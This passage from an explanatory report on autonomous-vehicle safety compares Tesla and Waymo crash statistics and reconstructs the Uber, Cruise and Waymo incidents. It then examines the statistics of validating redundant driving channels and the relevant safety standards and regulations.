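The first two rows use Tesla's estimates for human drivers, and the third uses Waymo's benchmark for Austin. If Tesla's estimates are sound, the taxis very probably have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on those roads. But the record provides almost no information about serious injuries, because a fleet five times as dangerous as human drivers would still have had a 7% chance of recording none.

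The data don't show that Tesla's taxis are safer than Waymo's either. At Waymo's average rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would be expected to have about two over this distance, and would have a 12% chance of having none.

A clean record early on can also make a fleet look safer than it is. In July, Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reported a similar claim from Tesla. If "notable" meant an injury, a fleet with the human crash rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving those 380,000 miles without a notable incident.

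### US investigations of Tesla in late 2026

Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* traces the federal investigations of Tesla back to 2021. The main ones since 2024 are below.

| Opened | Subject | Vehicles | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Whether Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall prevents misuse | About 2 million | Review of the recall |
| October 2024 | FSD in glare, dust and other poor visibility | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
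| October 2025 | FSD breaking traffic laws | 2.88 million | Preliminary evaluation |
| September 2026 | Safety certification of the Cybercab | About 1,000 | Audit |
| October 2026 | Taxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Petition under review |

NHTSA had found nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it moved the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that follows a preliminary evaluation and can lead to a recall. The traffic-law investigation began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Six of the crash reports describe a car using FSD that entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

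The two newest NHTSA files concern Tesla's robotaxis. In one, NHTSA (2026) is examining the data Tesla used to certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The other is based on a petition about school-zone speeding that includes three videos, and NHTSA (2026) lists no crashes in that file. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*, the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

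### Why the crash rates can't rank the designs

Changing the definition of a crash can change which company looks safer. Tesla's 830 major collisions amount to 0.19 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.29 if it includes crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys, but 0.05, about a quarter of Tesla's, if it includes only those in which the Waymo's own airbags deploy. The second definition is closer to Tesla's, but the comparison is still between supervised cars on all kinds of road and driverless cars on city streets.

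Differences in road type can also distort the comparison. Suppose system A has 0.1 airbag crashes per million highway miles and 0.6 per million city miles, while system B has 0.2 and 0.9. A is safer on both types of road. But if A does 10% of its driving on highways and B does 80%, their overall rates are 0.55 and 0.34 crashes per million miles, which makes B appear safer.

Supervision matters even more, because when a Tesla owner takes over to avoid a cyclist, the network has failed but the crash data don't record the failure. Supervision can also make a system more dangerous if drivers stop paying attention. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver told investigators he was asleep with FSD on, but according to Digital Trends, they had not confirmed that FSD was active.

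Reporting rules also differ between systems and have changed over time. Until 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial contact, such as scraping the underside on a car-park ramp. Reports on driver-assistance systems mainly cover crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian or cyclist. Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes in federal records over six months, but in 41% of Waymo's reported vehicle collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

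Waymo and Tesla differ in more than their architecture. They use different sensors, and Waymo's maps are more detailed. Both have staff who can help a car remotely, and Motorhead notes five teleoperator interventions in Tesla's reports. If Waymo has fewer crashes, the reason could be its extra sensors, maps, remote staff, cautious choice of roads or way of training its networks.

Finally, each company's crash record covers more than one design. Waymo began accumulating its 271 million miles years before it published its current architecture. All the Tesla crash figures above come from versions of FSD earlier than version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* quotes Tesla's claim of "25x better handling of safety critical cases" for the new version.

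The available data don't provide comparable crash rates for other driverless services. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but neither company supplied the driverless mileage needed to calculate a rate. The California DMV recorded more than 9 million miles driven under testing permits by all permit holders in the year to November 2025, but test mileage is of little use for assessing commercial service.

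### Uber: a person the car had already detected

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, reconstructed the failure in a 2019 report.

The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away, roughly four times the distance it needed to stop with hard braking. But the perception software kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't track her steady movement across the road. It predicted that an "other" object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would usually follow its lane. The software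 didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because the system raised too many false alarms. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash completely. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking fully as soon as the car detected the danger would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph.

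This was mainly a failure at the interfaces between modules. The sensors detected an obstacle in time, but the prediction module didn't receive the history it needed. Joint training might have led the stages to preserve that history, but a conventional repair could also do so. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. So the crash doesn't show that the company needed an end-to-end network.

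The car also had a second channel that could have helped, the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving so that the two wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

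The human operator, who was the last safeguard, was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management, including its failure to guard against inattentive operators.

### Cruise: a fallback that caused harm

A fallback can also make a crash worse. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and carried out its usual response of pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet.

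Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. Engineers hired to investigate found that a camera had briefly captured the woman's legs, but the software hadn't recognised that she was under the car. Stopping in the lane would have been safer than completing the fallback manoeuvre.

### Waymo: the same mistake in every car

In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The company said its software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move, and it recalled 444 cars. Each car had several kinds of sensor, but the two had a coincident failure: both ran the same prediction software and made the same mistake.

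Waymo's school-bus violations lasted much longer. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. By December, the school district in Austin had counted about 20 violations, several of them after Waymo said it had updated its software. The company recalled just over 3,000 cars that month, but more violations followed, and the NTSB also opened an investigation in January 2026.

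Waymo's validation layer is meant to enforce traffic laws, yet its cars kept passing the buses. The layer may have lacked a suitable rule, or it may have received wrong information about the bus from the driving model. Lidar and radar couldn't have read the bus's lights. The layer may also have accepted the path because it counted the car's earlier stop as long enough. Waymo hasn't published enough detail to show which of these happened.

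At least one violation involved a human mistake. In Austin in January 2026, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The assistant provided an independent second opinion, but the car had no safeguard against a wrong answer.

Despite these violations, Waymo's injury rate remained far below the human benchmark. A system can have a low average crash rate and still make systematic errors in a rare situation, especially if nobody is in the way when they occur.

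### Is there a comparable case for an end-to-end system?

No official investigation appears to have traced a crash to a specific fault inside an end-to-end driving network. The closest is NHTSA's visibility investigation of Tesla. Digital Trends reports the agency's concern that the software meant to detect when glare or dust is blocking a camera may fail to do so, or may not warn the driver adequately. If NHTSA confirms this, the fault would be in the monitoring software, and the investigation might still not explain why the network drove badly.

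Records of fatal crashes don't show a clear cause either. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that companies' filings are heavily redacted in the public federal records. The same is true of the crash described in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). Even when a system was on, that doesn't prove it caused the crash. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that investigators found the driver had overridden FSD in another fatal crash.

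The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that end-to-end systems are reliable. Uber's logs contained labels, predicted paths and a timed braking delay, which let investigators find the fault. An end-to-end network may leave no comparable record, and Tesla withholds many of its crash descriptions. Modular systems may therefore have more known faults partly because their faults are easier to find.

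### Evidence that would isolate the architecture

A fair test would use the same car, sensors, maps, roads and level of supervision, and change only one part of the design. For example, a company could add a second channel to a randomly chosen half of its cars and compare the two halves. Serious crashes are so rare that this comparison would need a very large fleet.

A quicker method is to run the second channel in the background on every car, recording what it would have done but having no control. Engineers could then count how often it disagreed with the main system and review those moments. If they found 200 dangerous plans from the main system and the second channel had rejected 180 of them, it would have missed 10%, enough to remove most of the benefit that independent failures would give. The engineers would also have to count the safe plans it rejected.

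If engineers reviewed only the disagreements, they would miss the most important cases, where both channels make the same mistake. To find these, they would also need to check a random sample of ordinary driving and examine every crash and near miss. A company would have to publish the number of joint failures as well as how often the checker intervened.

No driverless-car company appears to have published such a comparison from its fleet. Volvo's simulation of the Uber crash compared the same car in the same scene with and without a second channel, but it covered only one crash. The simulator tests of the planner Lao Siji with and without its hand-written speed rule covered hundreds of scenes, but they measured the effect of only one rule on one planner.

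## Can either design be shown safe enough before it is used?

No manufacturer can prove by test driving alone, before release, that its car will kill fewer people than human drivers do. If the channels in a redundant design fail independently, engineers can test each one to a modest level and multiply the failure rates to estimate how often all of them will fail at once. But proving that the channels fail independently takes about as much testing as this method would save.

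### The rule of three

The upper limit on the injury-crash rate of Tesla's taxis, which had no such crashes in 3.1 million miles, comes from a general rule. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on p:

e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

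Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. US roads had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. The second and fourth rows below come from their report, and the others use the same approach.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Driving needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
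|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no higher than the human one, if nobody is injured | 3.9 million miles | 9 weeks |
| Death rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| The same, if one person dies | 435 million miles | 20 years |
| The car's own death rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 400 years |
| At most one failure per billion hours, if there are none | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

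Waymo's taxis had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but those miles were driven in commercial service, and the software changed during that time. A million cars driving an hour a day would take about eight years to accumulate 3 billion hours, and the public would be riding in them throughout.

A car also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. For a 90% chance, its death rate would need to be about 28 times lower than that of human drivers.

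Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They show that an observer who starts with no opinion about the unknown failure rate, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of a further t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only a 50% chance of another thousand, and it would take a billion such hours of testing to give the same chance of a billion more.

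Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because those that remain take longer and longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four.

### Testing two channels separately

Suppose two channels each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Showing this directly would take 300 million hours without a joint failure. Showing that each channel fails in no more than one hour out of 10,000 would take only 30,000 hours without a failure, and the same drives can test both channels. To be 95% confident that both channels meet this limit, engineers would need about 37,000 hours.

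Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) makes this argument for a car with one camera channel and one channel for radar and lidar. Mobileye says separate channels can reduce the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands, both for the first release and for later updates. This matches the calculation above, so its arithmetic is correct if the two channels fail independently.

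*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) leaves a little more room for sensing systems to fail together. It sets a target of 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures, and 10,000 hours for each of two sensing systems. If the two failed independently, they would fail together about once every 100 million hours, so they could do so ten times as often and still meet the target. Even then, the second system could fail in only one in 1,000 of the hours when the first one does.

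### Mobileye's bound for nearly independent failures

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, use a weaker condition than exact independence. They call failure z₁ "c-approximately independent" of failure z₂ if

P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ c × P(z₁).

In words, a failure of the second channel makes a failure of the first at most c times more likely. If T channels all meet this condition with respect to the ones before them, then

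P(all fail) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

In their example, three channels each fail about once in a million cases and c is 1.1. The bound is then 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. If c is 1,000, the same formula gives 10⁻⁹, which is 750 million times higher. (The formula applies c even to the first channel, which has no earlier channel to depend on. Without that extra factor, the second result would be 10⁻¹².)

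For channels that fail once in a million cases, a c of 1,000 means that the second channel fails in only one in 1,000 of the cases where the first does. One pair of student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had a c of about 150, although those programs failed about a thousand times more often than these channels. If the channels in this example share a tenth of their failures, c is 100,000 and the formula gives a bound of one in 1,000, which is useless because a single channel already does better. If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable but the shared fraction stays the same, c rises tenfold.

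Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much data the bound requires. If none of the three channels fails in 10 million examples, their result puts each channel's failure rate below about 1.6 in a million with 95% confidence. If c is 1.1, the chance that all three fail together is then below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Without an assumption about c, the rule of three shows only that this chance is below 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the same examples, so the rest of the improvement comes from the assumed value of c.

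They contrast this with an end-to-end system, which needs on the order of 1/ε examples to show a failure rate of ε. But this compares one channel with several. The formula for several channels could also apply to two end-to-end networks with separate sensors, but not to a single-channel pipeline.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a different argument for splitting the task. A car that detects vehicles everywhere in the image, and then reacts to the dangerous ones, fails only when the detector misses a vehicle in a dangerous position. If a dangerous vehicle appears in one image in 1,000 and the detector misses one vehicle in 10,000, the failure rate is at most one in 10 million, provided that the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than others. This assumption is plausible for ordinary cars, which are easier to see close up, but less plausible for a lorry lying on its side across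 the lane, which would rarely appear anywhere else.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's total also includes the chance that the car fails even though every module worked. They assume this chance is close to zero and give a burst tyre as an example. In Uber's fatal crash, however, the sensors detected the woman in time, and the car failed because the software discarded information between detection and prediction. Such a loss counts towards the chance assumed to be close to zero, unless engineers have written a requirement that covers it.

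### Why tests can't confirm independence

Suppose again that each channel fails once in a million cases. To confirm a c of 1.1, engineers have to show that the second channel fails in no more than 1.1 in a million of the cases where the first one fails. By the rule of three, they need about 2.7 million failures of the first channel, with the second working every time. Collecting that many failures takes about 2.7 trillion cases, the same number needed to test the pair directly for a joint failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻¹².

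Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that a three-version vote fails whenever two versions fail together. Showing that the vote fails less than once in a billion hours therefore requires showing that each pair fails together less often than that. Multiplying the versions' individual failure rates avoids measuring the pairs, but it assumes that the versions fail independently, which is what has to be shown.

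In one of their examples, each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, each pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the real rate of joint failure is once in 10 million hours. Even at that rate, the three versions would have a 92% chance of running together for 100 years without a joint failure. An engineer who took such a run as evidence of independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 300. Experiments at such low rates can therefore refute independence if joint failures occur, but they can't confirm it.

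Experience from earlier projects is also weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n previous projects. An observer who started with no opinion should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Even after ten pairs of channels had proved sufficiently independent, the eleventh would have a one-in-12 chance of not being so.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculate what this means for perception networks. If two networks each fail with a small probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability of about ρp + p². The table gives their most favourable estimates of how many labelled images are needed to show that perception is safe enough for German roads. These estimates assume one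 image every ten metres, a car ten times safer than a human driver, and half of the permitted risk reserved for perception.

| System under test | Labelled images | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two networks, independent failures | 52 million | about €40 million |
| Two networks, correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | about €29 billion |

Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the cost 700-fold here. Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations in small networks trained to recognise handwritten letters. Two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71, and changing the architecture or starting weights had almost no effect. Training them on separate data reduced the correlation to 0.58. These networks misread about one letter in ten, so the figures may not apply to highly reliable networks. Gottschalk and colleagues also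 trained networks to fail on different inputs, which could reduce the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse.

Engineers can also use physical causes to argue that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli accept that computers with separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding can break down independently. A similar argument partly works for a camera and a radar, but it doesn't cover labelling errors that both networks learned from. No physical law gives a value such as 1.1 for c either.

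### Weaker claims that evidence can support

Engineers can measure how often channels fail together instead of assuming that they fail independently. Suppose a camera channel fails 300 times in 3 million hours of supervised driving, and a radar and lidar channel works each time. By the rule of three, the second channel fails in at most 1% of the first one's failures, with 95% confidence. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail together at most once in a million hours, and c, the ratio of this rate to the rate expected under independence, is at most 100.

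Those 3 million hours would support the same limit if engineers had counted only joint failures. But if engineers later change the second channel, they can replay the 300 recordings through it without driving the distance again, as long as nobody used the recordings to train it.

Another method is conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what assessors already believe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a version of it to self-driving cars. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the most cautious result (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

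For example, assessors might be 90% sure, from the design and earlier tests, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The most cautious assumption is that, if they are wrong, the car's rate is just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect. They would then need 76 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver. If they were only 50% sure at the start, they would need 300 million miles, which is more than the rule of three requires. The lower mileage depends on the initial 90% confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that such confidence needs a scientific basis.

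A company can also limit the harm while it collects evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation supports stronger predictions. This exposes fewer people while the uncertainty is greatest, but it doesn't prove safety before use.

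Designers can accept lower reliability from the complex software if a separate system also protects against failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could claim fewer than one failure per 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so the plant needed separate protection as well. A driverless car has fewer such options, because a simple backup can brake but can't drive. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stressed that they had never set one numerical limit for all software. The failure rate that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather.

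### What each design adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Test mileage alone is not enough evidence for any design, so a safety case also needs other kinds, which some designs make easier to collect.

| Evidence | Pipeline of separately trained modules | Monolithic network | Redundant channels |
|---|---|---|---|
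| Requirements | For each module and for the whole car | Mainly for the whole car | For each channel, plus a limit on joint failures |
| Fault injection | Corrupt or delete any intermediate result | Corrupt the sensor data or the hardware | Disable or corrupt one channel |
| Simulation | The planner can run on simulated object lists | Needs realistic sensor data | Each channel alone, then all together |
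| After an update | Retest the module, then the whole car | Retest the whole car | Retest the channel, then joint failures |

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. In a pipeline, engineers can delete a pedestrian from the object list for half a second and check whether the planner still brakes. A monolithic network has no such list, so engineers would have to alter the input video instead. A jointly trained pipeline allows the object-list test if its intermediate outputs keep their meaning.

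Requirements for a module are useful only if they reflect what matters for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second. An error of 5 metres in the vehicle's position is only about 3% of the distance, but it can determine whether the vehicle appears to be on the roadside or in the car's lane, and so whether the car drives on or brakes firmly. They therefore propose measuring position relative to the lanes.

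Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests on any design. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that this shifts the doubt to whether engineers can trust the simulator and the program that judges the results. A pipeline's planner needs only positions and speeds, so engineers can test it without simulating convincing camera images, which removes one source of that doubt. Testing the perception module still requires real or realistic images.

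### Retesting after an update

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the software version that was tested, and every version needs some road testing. A company that updates its cars every month could not drive 275 million test miles with each version.

Modules reduce this work but don't remove it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing the sensing system on recordings of human driving, so that engineers can repeat the test offline after every major update. They acknowledge that recordings of the car's own driving would be more suitable, but those would require new drives whenever the driving policy changed. The planner also needs retesting when the perception module changes, because the new module may make different mistakes, even if it makes fewer.

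An end-to-end network is harder to retest in parts, because retraining can change any of its weights. If engineers freeze some stages, as Lao Siji's developers did, they need to test only the retrained stages and their effect on the whole car.

With two separate channels, engineers can update one without changing the other. But if the updated channel fails less often, its remaining failures may be the ones it shares with the other channel. Testing the new version on Mobileye's small data set for updates would show that it meets its own limit, but not whether c has changed.

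*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites methods that let assessors count safe operation from before a change as evidence for the changed system, if they have grounds to believe that the change was an improvement. How much they can count depends on the strength of that belief. If there is a 10% chance that an update made the car more dangerous than the limit, the old version's record can't support more than 90% confidence in the new one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that in some large systems a fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

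### What the road-vehicle standards require

ISO 26262 gives credit for redundancy without requiring a measured value of c. Engineers can divide one ASIL D safety requirement between two elements and develop each to the less demanding ASIL B, if the elements are sufficiently independent. They have to look for anything that could make both fail, such as a shared power supply, sensor or piece of code, and show that they have dealt with it. Two copies of the same program generally aren't independent enough. The limit on random hardware failures still applies to the whole system.

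For two neural networks, the same analysis should cover shared training data, labels and pretrained backbones. The current edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, gives little specific guidance on trained networks. It derives from IEC 61508, a general industrial standard that comes closer to requiring statistical evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating the most critical software, while noting that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

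Three newer documents cover more of what can go wrong in a learned system:

- ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a network that doesn't recognise a man behind a sheet of plywood. Engineers try to make known dangerous situations safe and to find unknown ones. The manufacturer sets its own criterion for acceptable risk.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data. It is a publicly available specification, which is a step short of a full international standard.
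- UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists what the case must address and requires companies to check it against experience on the road, but sets no pass mark for crash rates.

None of these documents prohibits end-to-end networks, but they call for more than a low average failure rate. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) similarly argue that a car should crash no more often than human drivers and also avoid unreasonable risks, with the company stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. A fleet that rarely injures anyone but keeps passing stopped school buses could meet the first condition and fail the second.

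United Nations rules matter in countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. Negotiators scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving for a vote in June 2026. Their draft combines an audit of the company's safety management, a safety case, track and road tests, and reporting of incidents after release. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so Waymo and Tesla didn't need a federal regulator to accept a safety case before their taxis carried passengers.
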